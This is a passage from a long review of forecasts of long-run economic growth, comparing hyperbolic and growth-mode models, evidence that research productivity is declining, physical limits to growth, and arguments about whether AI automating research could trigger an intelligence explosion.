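| 0 | never | never |
| 0.55 | after about 55 years | after about 61 years |
| 1 | after about 30 years | after about 33 years |

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each takes less time than the last. When *B* is 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and the total never exceeds 33.3 years. The middle value, 0.55, is Roodman's estimate for gross world product since 10,000 BCE. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses a different series for world output, implies a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

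Nobody takes the model's infinite output literally. But in the model, growth reaches 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, several years before output becomes infinite. The economy is then only about 10 times its present size if *B* is 1, and about 66 times if *B* is 0.55. So the fact that output can't be infinite doesn't show that growth can't become explosive.

The table illustrates the formula, and such projections have a discouraging record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and announced, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

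### Roodman's randomized history

A smooth growth curve leaves out setbacks such as the fall of Rome and the Black Death. Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation to test whether the blow-up would still occur if history were partly a matter of luck. To do this he used stochastic calculus, which economists also use to price stock options. In his model a shock has lasting effects, because a smaller economy grows more slowly afterwards.

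He fitted the model to gross world product from 10,000 BCE, when he estimates it at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. He then simulated history thousands of times from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty runs, the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

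When Roodman started the simulations from 2019 instead, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of no explosion ever was 1 in 10^69. His calculation accounts for the randomness of history and the uncertainty in his fitted parameters, but it assumes that the model's structure is right, and nearly all the real doubt is about that assumption.

The 2047 date is much earlier than the 61 years in the table above would imply. With *B* at 0.55, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 requires initial growth of roughly 6.5%, about twice the actual rate. The date is early because today's growth is a temporary shortfall relative to the fitted curve. The shortfall has since widened. Roodman's simpler curve without shocks, which also ends in 2047, reaches $500 trillion in 2037. It passes through about $130 trillion in 2026, whereas an economy that grew by 3%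 a year from 2019 would have reached about $90 trillion by then.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with the model's predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier high figures. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been lower than predicted. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long-run pattern predicts.

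He thinks the infinity his model reaches in 2047 is a sign that it neglects some factor that will start to matter before then, not a forecast. For example, new technology takes time to spread, and that delay alone rules out infinite output, though output could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the model's explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse, and he names AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

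### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output over two million years as three periods of exponential growth instead of a single curve. Each period has its own constant doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
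| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In this account, a faster mode of growth starts in a small part of the economy and keeps growing at its own rate until it is large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole. The transition from hunting to farming was sharp because farming took land and labour away from hunting, while the transition to industry was gradual because industry and farming helped each other. Hanson tentatively suggests that the industrial mode began with organized science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

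Hanson then considers how fast growth would be after another transition if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming's doubling time was about 250 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was about 140 times shorter than farming's. He adds a third case, the step from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting populations, which shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 150. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An alternative version of his model, which adds four exponentials, gives a range from about 18 days to four years.

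His dates for the next transition vary more. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the transition should already have happened, in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. He also refitted the models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only a 22-fold rise because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

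The preferred version fits the following quarter of a century badly. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. At the midpoint of the transition, which the model places around 2020, growth should be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5%, but the world economy grew at about 3%. Roodman's curve also predicted faster growth than occurred. The slow growth of recent decades therefore counts against any model in which growth should still have been rising, whether it describes history as steps or as a curve.

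### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately. In reality, people can only have children so fast. That limit hardly mattered while technology improved slowly, but once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person began to rise and kept rising.

In England, the Black Death of 1348–49 and the plagues that followed reduced the population, and the survivors became richer because each had more land. When the population recovered between about 1450 and 1550, incomes fell again, as Malthus would have predicted. From about 1650, population and income rose together. This evidence suggests that England began to escape subsistence more than a century before steam-powered factories, so the Industrial Revolution looks less sudden in England than in figures for the whole world.

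As incomes rose, people at first had more surviving children, but beyond some level of income they had fewer. Kremer lists several of economists' explanations, including the rising value of parents' time, especially women's, and longer education. He built this pattern into a fuller version of the model, in which population growth first rises with income and then falls. This version produces a long acceleration followed by a slowdown, which demographers call the demographic transition. World population growth stopped rising in the 1960s, and economic growth stopped accelerating at about the same time. This fits the model, since the supply of new inventors no longer grew faster and faster.

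The same fuller model shows why growth since then has been steady and has not collapsed. Kremer adopts a more flexible rule for ideas from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*^ψ / *A*^(1 − φ)

Here ψ measures how much extra people add to research, and φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. When φ is below 1, as Jones thinks likely, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last. If population grows at a constant rate *n*, technology eventually grows at a constant rate of ψ*n*/(1 − φ). If population instead expands whenever technology allows, growth accelerates, with *B* equal to ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ).

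The same rule for ideas therefore produces both patterns, because population responds differently to output in each. Assuming productivity growth of 2%, population growth of 1% and α of two thirds, Kremer finds that φ of 0.4 and ψ of 1.2 match both modern growth and a historical *B* of 1. Accounting for both periods is a considerable strength of the theory, since a forecaster who treats the last 150 years as typical has to set aside the previous ten thousand. But the theory has enough adjustable parameters that fitting two broad facts is not a severe test.

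### Replacing children with computers

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), another study for Open Philanthropy, starts from this explanation. For ten thousand years, labour, capital and technology were all "accumulable", meaning that each increased when output increased. Labour stopped being accumulable after the demographic transition, because richer societies no longer produced more people. Davidson argues that AI could make it accumulable again. If AI systems can do the work that people do, including research, a larger economy can build more computers to run more AI workers, who produce more ideas and increase output further. A new AI worker also takes much less time to produce than an adult with a degree.

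Roodman shows how strong this loop is with an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation's output adds the same number of units to each of the four inputs. After one generation, there are two units of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. The next generation adds four units to each input, making six, and output is 36. The one after that adds 36, and output is 1,764. If technology stayed at one unit, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. If labour stayed fixed as well, growth would slow.

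Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, draws on Davidson's report to address how much would have to be automated for growth to become explosive. In most growth models, automating all research and all production of goods is enough. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough. If automation merely moves faster than in the past, growth should start to rise before automation is complete.

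Growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. The formula for *B* implies that growth speeds up if ψ/(1 − φ), the percentage by which technology eventually improves when the number of researchers rises by 1%, is larger than the share of output that goes to inputs in fixed supply. In Kremer's farming economy, the fixed input was land, with a share of a third, and his parameters put ψ/(1 − φ) at 2, far above that share. In an economy run by AI, the fixed inputs would be land, scarce materials and any work that only people can do or that others insist people do.

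The condition is harder to meet than it appears from Kremer's numbers, which use total population to measure research effort. If the number of researchers is used instead, and it grows by 4% a year while productivity grows by 1%, then ψ/(1 − φ) is only 0.25. Growth would accelerate if fixed inputs took a tenth of output but not if they took a third. The fixed share can also change, which is the bottleneck argument of the normal-technology view in mathematical form. If AI makes almost everything cheap except a few services that require people, spending shifts towards those services, their share rises, and the condition may eventually fail.

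The case for explosive growth is therefore most convincing for strong AGI, and much weaker for AI that can do most human tasks but not all. Even with strong AGI, growth of 30% a year would need factories, power stations and computers to multiply at that pace. Governments could forbid some of it, investors could decline to fund it, and physical limits would eventually stop it. None of these obstacles appears in the historical data, because nobody has yet tried to grow an economy that fast. The long record can show that growth responds to the number of people having ideas, but judging whether machines can take those people's place requires evidence about AI, including evidence on feedback within AI software.

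### How much of the record is real

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Nobody disputes that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel argues that this could have been a single change from a slow rate to a fast one, with no long acceleration before it.

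His first objection is to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who compiled the most widely used series for world output, also describes the long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *WEEK 2*, his notes for a graduate course (DeLong, 2026).

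The studies also share their sources. DeLong (1998) based his world output series on Kremer's population figures. Hanson used DeLong's series with different numbers for prehistory, and AI Impacts used it too. Roodman's series begins with the same population estimate of 4 million. Their shared finding that growth accelerated before 1500 therefore rests largely on one set of guesses.

A 50% error in one of those guesses can reverse the finding. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE and by about 0.061% a year between 1 CE and 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in 1 CE was 50% higher than the table's figure, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which is a slowdown. The modern increase is much more robust. Population grew by about 0.33% a year from 1500 to 1900, and a 50% error in the figure for 1500 would still leave that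 rate at 0.23% or more.

Kremer anticipated part of this problem. He argued that random errors should hide his pattern more than create it, because an estimate that is too low in one period makes the following growth look too fast, and so makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also thought that the historians who compiled the figures expected population to jump after big inventions and then level off, so their expectations would not have slanted the figures towards his model. These are fair answers to the charge of bias, but they don't show that the estimates are more than guesses.

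Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, including estimates of ancient populations based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. These often show bursts of growth limited to particular regions and times, and he judged the best-grounded series to be weak evidence against smooth acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote the longest reply, doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel put the chance that the dates are useless for this question at about one in three.

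Income records for single countries are better than estimates of world population, and they go back far enough to be useful. *Human wealth evolution* (Sibani and Rasmussen, 2020) fits a hyperbolic equation to about eight centuries of income per head in Britain, France and Sweden. In its model, growth feeds on itself through communication instead of population. Richer societies build better ways to exchange ideas, which makes them richer. The fitted curves reach infinity in 2026 for Britain, 2045 for France and 2023 for Sweden. British data ending in 1750 gave a date close to the final one, but the French and Swedish data did so only when they ran to 1950 or later.

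This is some evidence that income in these countries rose faster than exponentially over the whole period, but it is poor evidence about the future. Sweden's date has passed with nothing unusual happening, and Britain's is this year. Davidson also notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, so a curve with an ever-rising growth rate does not fit the most recent and best-measured data.

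### A smooth curve, a few jumps, or one accident

Garfinkel's second argument is that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of ideas in causing growth. He thinks farming societies before 1500 grew as much by clearing land, spreading crops and animals, and accumulating draught animals and tools as by inventing things. He regards modern economies as different in kind, with energy from fossil fuels, widespread schooling, modern finance and deliberate research.

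Some of the changes look like accidents. Potatoes and maize reached Europe and Asia from the Americas after 1492 and fed a surge in population that had little to do with how many inventors were alive. For England, Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that a trade boom made wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, which made labour-saving machines profitable to build. In Allen's account, the habit of developing such machines then sustained itself and spread. If growth sped up because of a coincidence like this, history has no general tendency to accelerate that AI could resume.

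Christiano replied that a sudden jump is less likely if growth had many causes. If schooling, finance, trade and energy each raised growth at different times, growth should have risen gradually. Someone who believes in a jump has to explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries of each other, and that historians think some of them caused others. He conceded that historians' causal diagrams are never entirely satisfying. In Allen's account, the trade boom that led England to industrialize was itself an earlier acceleration, which is a further difficulty.

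Christiano also objected to treating the curve and the three exponentials as equally plausible at the outset. The three-exponential model, with its two separate jumps, has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. People consider it mainly because of the traditional idea that farming and industry were revolutions, which rests on much the same guesswork Garfinkel distrusts. Christiano thinks growth clearly rose continuously after 1500, where the data are good, and three exponentials fit that pattern very badly. He provisionally accepted Garfinkel's main empirical point, that the figures for 1 CE to 1500 are too noisy to show anything. But he counted changes within the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 as only about a third of the evidence for deciding between a curve and jumps.

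Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against Kremer's claim that growth is proportional to size, meaning that *B* is 1. But growth accelerates and eventually becomes infinite for any *B* above 0, though more slowly when *B* is smaller, so rejecting 1 doesn't settle whether growth has accelerated. Garfinkel's regression on population data up to 1700 gave a range for *B* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value but includes both steady exponential growth (*B* = 0) and an acceleration nearly as strong as Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so the evidence from before 1700 can't distinguish between them.

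Roodman agreed that growth may be best described as a series of episodes. Output in 1820 was unlikely under his model, which had already shown him that the Industrial Revolution was larger than random variation around a smooth trend would normally produce. He thought there was a significant chance that all the episodes are over. But he did not think that episodic growth implies a calmer future, since Hanson had also treated growth as a series of episodes and projected an economy that doubles in weeks.

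Karnofsky similarly says in his note that his case would be somewhat weaker if better data showed that growth came in jumps, because he would lose the projection of an infinite economy this century. He would still have the theoretical argument that AI workers could restart the loop, and he would still reject the idea that constant growth is so well established that predicting anything else requires extraordinary proof.

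Garfinkel's critique is a strong reason not to extrapolate a date for explosive growth from the historical record, since the first ten thousand years of data are largely guesses. It does much less to support a forecast of 3% growth for the rest of the century, because the world's growth rate has changed at least once, for reasons historians still dispute, and could change again. Christiano summarized what long-run history implies about another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", which he considered a large change from assuming that the future will look like the recent past.

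Estimates of how likely another transition is depend partly on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Measured in years, fast growth is very new, and one or two transitions in ten thousand years suggest a low chance of another by 2100. Christiano prefers to count doublings because, he argues, a larger and faster economy has more opportunities to change. By Hanson's count, hunting and farming each lasted seven to nine doublings and industry has already passed nine, so another transition would not be early. At 3% growth, the world economy will double about three more times by 2100. Two past transitions are too few to show which unit is right.

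## The view that growth will slow down

People who expect growth to slow down look at the same ten thousand years of history as people who expect it to accelerate, but they regard the last two centuries as the exception. During those centuries, population, schooling and organized research all expanded at once. None of these can expand forever as long as humans do the research, so they expect growth of 2% a year to be temporary. Incomes could keep rising for a long time, but more and more slowly.

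### Research that yields less each year

The main evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who start from a piece of accounting:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

When ideas are counted as percentage improvements, research productivity is the amount of growth per researcher. Many growth models assume that it stays constant. If it does, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at 2% forever.

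"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests whether research productivity has stayed constant in the United States. It measures growth by total factor productivity. It measures research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of male graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have risen 23-fold too. Growth fell somewhat instead, so research productivity dropped by a factor of 41. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

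Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows steadily by about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the pace of doubling hardly changed, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The rise in effort is 8-fold under their narrowest industry-wide count of spending and 26-fold under their broadest.

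"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had declined on seven of eight measures for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and in most of the listed companies in its sample. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern. The trend in medicine was less regular, and ideas in a field can evidently get easier to find for a while. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight to just over one between 1985 and 2006.

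One objection is that each technology eventually stops yielding improvements, but people keep inventing new ones, as electricity followed steam. The national figures partly answer this, because they include growth from new technologies and still show a steep decline in research productivity. A more serious problem is that the method credits all productivity growth to measured research. If companies spent more on research merely to defend their market position, research productivity would fall even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and say that cuts in basic research may also have contributed. Governments could reverse some of these causes, but could do little about a shortage of ideas.

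### Jones's model of growth

Charles Jones, one of the four economists, had already built a theory that fits these findings. It is called semi-endogenous because growth comes from ideas that people produce within the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the simple version takes as given. Like Kremer, Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea, so income per head depends on the total stock of ideas, *A*.

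Researchers, *R*, add to that stock according to the rule that Kremer borrowed from Jones, written here in different letters:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Growth can stay constant only if *R*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, which gives

growth rate of *A* = (λ / β) × growth rate of *R*

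If a fixed share of people do research, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Long-run growth is then proportional to population growth.

When λ is 1, the American data imply a β of about 3. At that value, growth of 2% a year requires research effort to rise by about 6% a year, and a population growing at 1% a year would sustain growth of only a third of a percent a year. For chips, β is about 0.2, so each gain made the next one harder by much less than in the economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because firms expanded their research so fast.

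The United States has long sustained growth per head of 2% a year, but Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of that growth since 1950. The rest came from longer education, better use of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people doing research around the world. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls such forces "inherently temporary". People cannot spend ever more of their lives in school, and the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. Once those forces ran out, growth would fall to roughly a fifth of 2%, or 0.4% a year.

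The slowdown could take a while to arrive. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) thought that China, India and other emerging economies might allow a few more decades of rapid growth in the number of researchers. Women are another large source of missed talent, since barriers have kept many of them from becoming inventors.

The model implies that growth could be slower or faster than a simple projection of 2%. If research effort has to double every 13 years, anyone who projects steady growth from 2026 to 2100 is assuming that it will rise about 52-fold. Growth should slow if it rises by less, but the same equation would predict faster growth if research effort rose faster than it has in the past.

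### What happens if the population shrinks

A population stays constant if women have slightly more than two children on average. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) uses United Nations figures in which the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Ideas cross borders, so a country's growth depends on the population of all the countries that produce ideas. A population decline in one country therefore matters less than a decline across all of them.

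If this wider population shrinks by 1% a year forever, all the research that people will ever do adds up to only 100 years of research at today's level. Jones calculates that if productivity starts out growing at 1% a year, income per head stops rising at 60% to 90% above its present level. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, it would stop at about 2.7 times the present level. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

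The table below applies his equation to 2026 to 2100, with λ = 1 and β = 3. It assumes that income per head initially grows by 2% a year and that the share of people doing research and their average skill stop rising immediately.

| Population | Growth of income per head in 2100 | Income per head in 2100, as a multiple of 2026 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 0.55% | 2.0 | Growth settles at 0.33% a year |
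| Stays constant | 0.37% | 1.8 | Growth fades, but income has no ceiling |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 0.23% | 1.6 | Income levels off at 1.9 times its 2026 level |

Steady growth of 2% would give a multiple of 4.3. Most of the shortfall appears even when the population keeps growing, so over this century the end of the temporary forces matters more than the birth rate. The table shows slower growth than a realistic forecast would, because those forces are unlikely to stop all at once. Jones describes his results as "not a forecast" and names several things that could prevent the Empty Planet, including AI, much longer lives, and the spread of groups with large families.

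### How long 2% growth could last

Resources could also run short. The best-known calculation of such a limit is in *This Can't Go On* by Holden Karnofsky, who expects growth to accelerate again. He calculates that 8,200 years of 2% annual growth would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. He then divides a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 9 × 10⁴² kilograms, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, and gets about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Nobody could leave the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

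The economy would reach one present-day world economy per atom after about 8,100 years of growth at 2% a year, 5,400 years at 3%, or 610 years at 30%. Energy might run out sooner. The blog Do the Math calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output in 1,350 years. At 30% a year, they would need it in less than 120 years.

Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, responds to the objection that value can grow without using more matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy gets a year made up entirely of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass even that total in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later each atom's year would have to be about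 20 billion times better still. He grants that this is not a mathematical proof, but it is a strong reason to think that 2% growth has to end at some point.

The calculation gives very little indication of when growth will slow. The 74 years to 2100 are less than 1% of 8,200, so a forecaster can accept every step and still expect 2% growth for the rest of the century. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky anticipates the objection that a limit thousands of years away doesn't matter yet, which is reasonable for a forecast of this century. The calculation also doesn't show whether growth will fall or rise first. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible endings, and he doesn't consider stagnation the most likely. An explosion would bring the economy to the limit sooner, but on his figures even an economy that doubled every year could keep growing for more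 than two centuries.

### Kurzweil, Modis and the missing bend

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether forecasters can yet foresee growth leveling off. Kurzweil thinks a succession of ever steeper S-curves keeps overall growth exponential, and he calls this succession the law of accelerating returns. According to Fisher and Severini, he took Moore's law as his template and extended the pattern to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. Modis argues that anything that grows under competition meets natural limits or diminishing returns, so the whole succession of S-curves should level off too.

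Modis himself forecast that internet use would level off near 72%, but American use is now about 92%, which illustrates the difficulty of estimating a ceiling from early data. If two S-curves have those ceilings and the same initial growth rate, *r*, then when 10% of people are online, use is growing at 0.86*r* on the lower curve and 0.89*r* on the higher one, a gap that ordinary noise in the data would hide. At 50%, the rates are 0.31*r* and 0.46*r*, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the curves have already begun to level off. Even late data give the right answer only if the ceiling doesn't change, and it may, for instance if phones bring online people who never owned a computer.

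Kurzweil's extrapolation is no safer, because no curve fitted to past technologies can show that another will arrive in time to continue the trend. Moore's law kept going for four decades only because firms increased their research effort 18-fold. Fisher and Severini treat the decline in research productivity as evidence against forecasters like Kurzweil, who would expect productivity to rise. That inference seems too quick. Exponential progress can continue while research productivity falls, but only if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, as it did for chips.

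### What AI researchers would have to do

The main reply to the slowdown view is that AI could do the work of producing ideas even if the population shrinks. Jones agrees that this is possible and writes that growth could speed up if machines replace people in that work. Fernald and Jones raised this possibility in 2014.

For this to work, AI has to add research effort every year. If it doubled every researcher's output once and then stopped improving, it would offset only about 13 years of declining research productivity. With β at 3 and λ at 1, sustained growth of 5% a year would require research effort to grow by 15% a year, and explosive growth of 30% would require about 90%. No human workforce could expand that fast for long, but a workforce of AI researchers might if people kept building enough computers to run it and the software kept improving.

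AI would also have to take over nearly all of the work. If scientists still had to do a tenth of every project themselves, at their present speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however fast AI did the rest. That would offset about 43 years of decline, after which the supply of human scientists would limit growth again. Laboratories and materials can be bottlenecks too. The spending that Bloom and colleagues counted as research effort paid for equipment as well as people, and many AI researchers sharing a few laboratories would spend much of their time waiting.

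Finally, returns to research must not collapse when effort grows far beyond past levels. The American estimate of β comes from a period in which effort rose 23-fold, and it may not hold for a thousandfold rise. A million copies of one AI system might have much the same ideas, which would lower λ, but they might also coordinate better than human scientists, which would raise it. Data on human researchers can't show which effect would be larger.

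## The view that AI will remove the conditions behind past trends

Every past technology has depended on people. Engineers had to invent and improve it, firms had to reorganize around it, and someone had to direct the machines from day to day. People who hold the self-improvement view think this dependence was the main limit on the pace of past technological change. If AI could do these jobs, especially the job of improving AI, that limit would be gone, so they don't regard the lack of a precedent as an objection.

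Technology has had feedback loops before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. But people still did most of the work to develop each generation of chips, and faster chips did not increase the number of engineers. Chan and his 21 co-authors, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI could take over a growing share of research, so that each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next. They concentrate on software, which includes algorithms, code and training data. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture.

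### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

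*The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by Vernor Vinge, quotes Good's forecast that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but that doesn't refute Good's argument about what would follow the machine's arrival. A more serious problem is that his conclusion needs another premise, because machines could keep designing better machines and the process could still fade if each improvement were smaller or took longer than the last.

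In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the missing premise with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to *k* new neutrons. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that were released after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that the result depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes, neither of which Good estimated, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium.

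### Hanson and Yudkowsky on when to set precedent aside

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about such an explosion in 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that long-run trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. Hanson accepted that growth could speed up, and had already used his growth modes to project an economy that doubles within weeks. But he put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

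Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using the tools themselves, keep the improvements secret, and emerge able to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

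He also argued that because new theories are easy to invent, people should test their concepts on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He expected believers in an intelligence explosion to explain why their case was exceptional, as investors had during the dotcom boom.

Yudkowsky thought the right method depended on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they understood each part precisely. For a project that resembles many earlier projects, the record of those projects is a better guide than the plan. But he thought that record is no longer a reliable guide when the causes behind it change. Forecasters then have to reason from the new causes, and should accept only loose, qualitative conclusions. He called this the weak inside view.

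His example was Moore's law. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. He rejected extending it unchanged past the point where AI does the engineering, because the speed of human thought was one of the main causes of the trend. He expected chips to improve faster if the engineers thought a million times faster, but he would not say by how much.

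In his later paper, Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. In American data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the Federal Reserve tried to exploit that relationship by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship changed. The statistics were accurate, but they described behaviour under the earlier policy. Yudkowsky also complains that users of the outside view each find a different comparison obvious. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of 0%.

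Yudkowsky's rule seems right, but it is easy to abuse, because anyone with a favourite theory can claim that the causes have changed. To use it fairly, a forecaster has to name the cause and show that the old trend depended on it. Research labour passes that test because steady growth has required so much of it. Engelbart's tools never replaced that labour, so his failure is a good precedent for AI that helps researchers but a poor one for AI that replaces them. Hanson put the chance that his own series of growth modes would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half, so he did not treat precedent as binding.

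### A growth model in which software does the research

Hanson had complained that accounts of an intelligence explosion lacked the detail usual in economic growth theory. Later researchers supplied it by adapting Jones's equation for the growth of ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the model in a few steps. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of computers can do. Then

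growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant for its productivity. As before, λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and φ is below 1 if each further percentage improvement takes more work than the last. (1 − φ is the β of Jones's model in the previous section.)

With human researchers, *L* depends on how many people the laboratories can hire. If AI does all the research, *L* equals *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing hardware devoted to research. Substituting this into the equation gives

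growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ + φ − 1)

If the hardware is fixed, *A* is the only thing on the right that changes. Growth speeds up if the exponent λ + φ − 1 is above zero, which means that λ must be larger than 1 − φ. Researchers usually write the condition as

*r* = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

In the long run, software's percentage growth rate is *r* times that of research effort. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, research effort grows at the same rate as software. So if *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce another of the same percentage size. Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, λ + φ, whose threshold is also 1.

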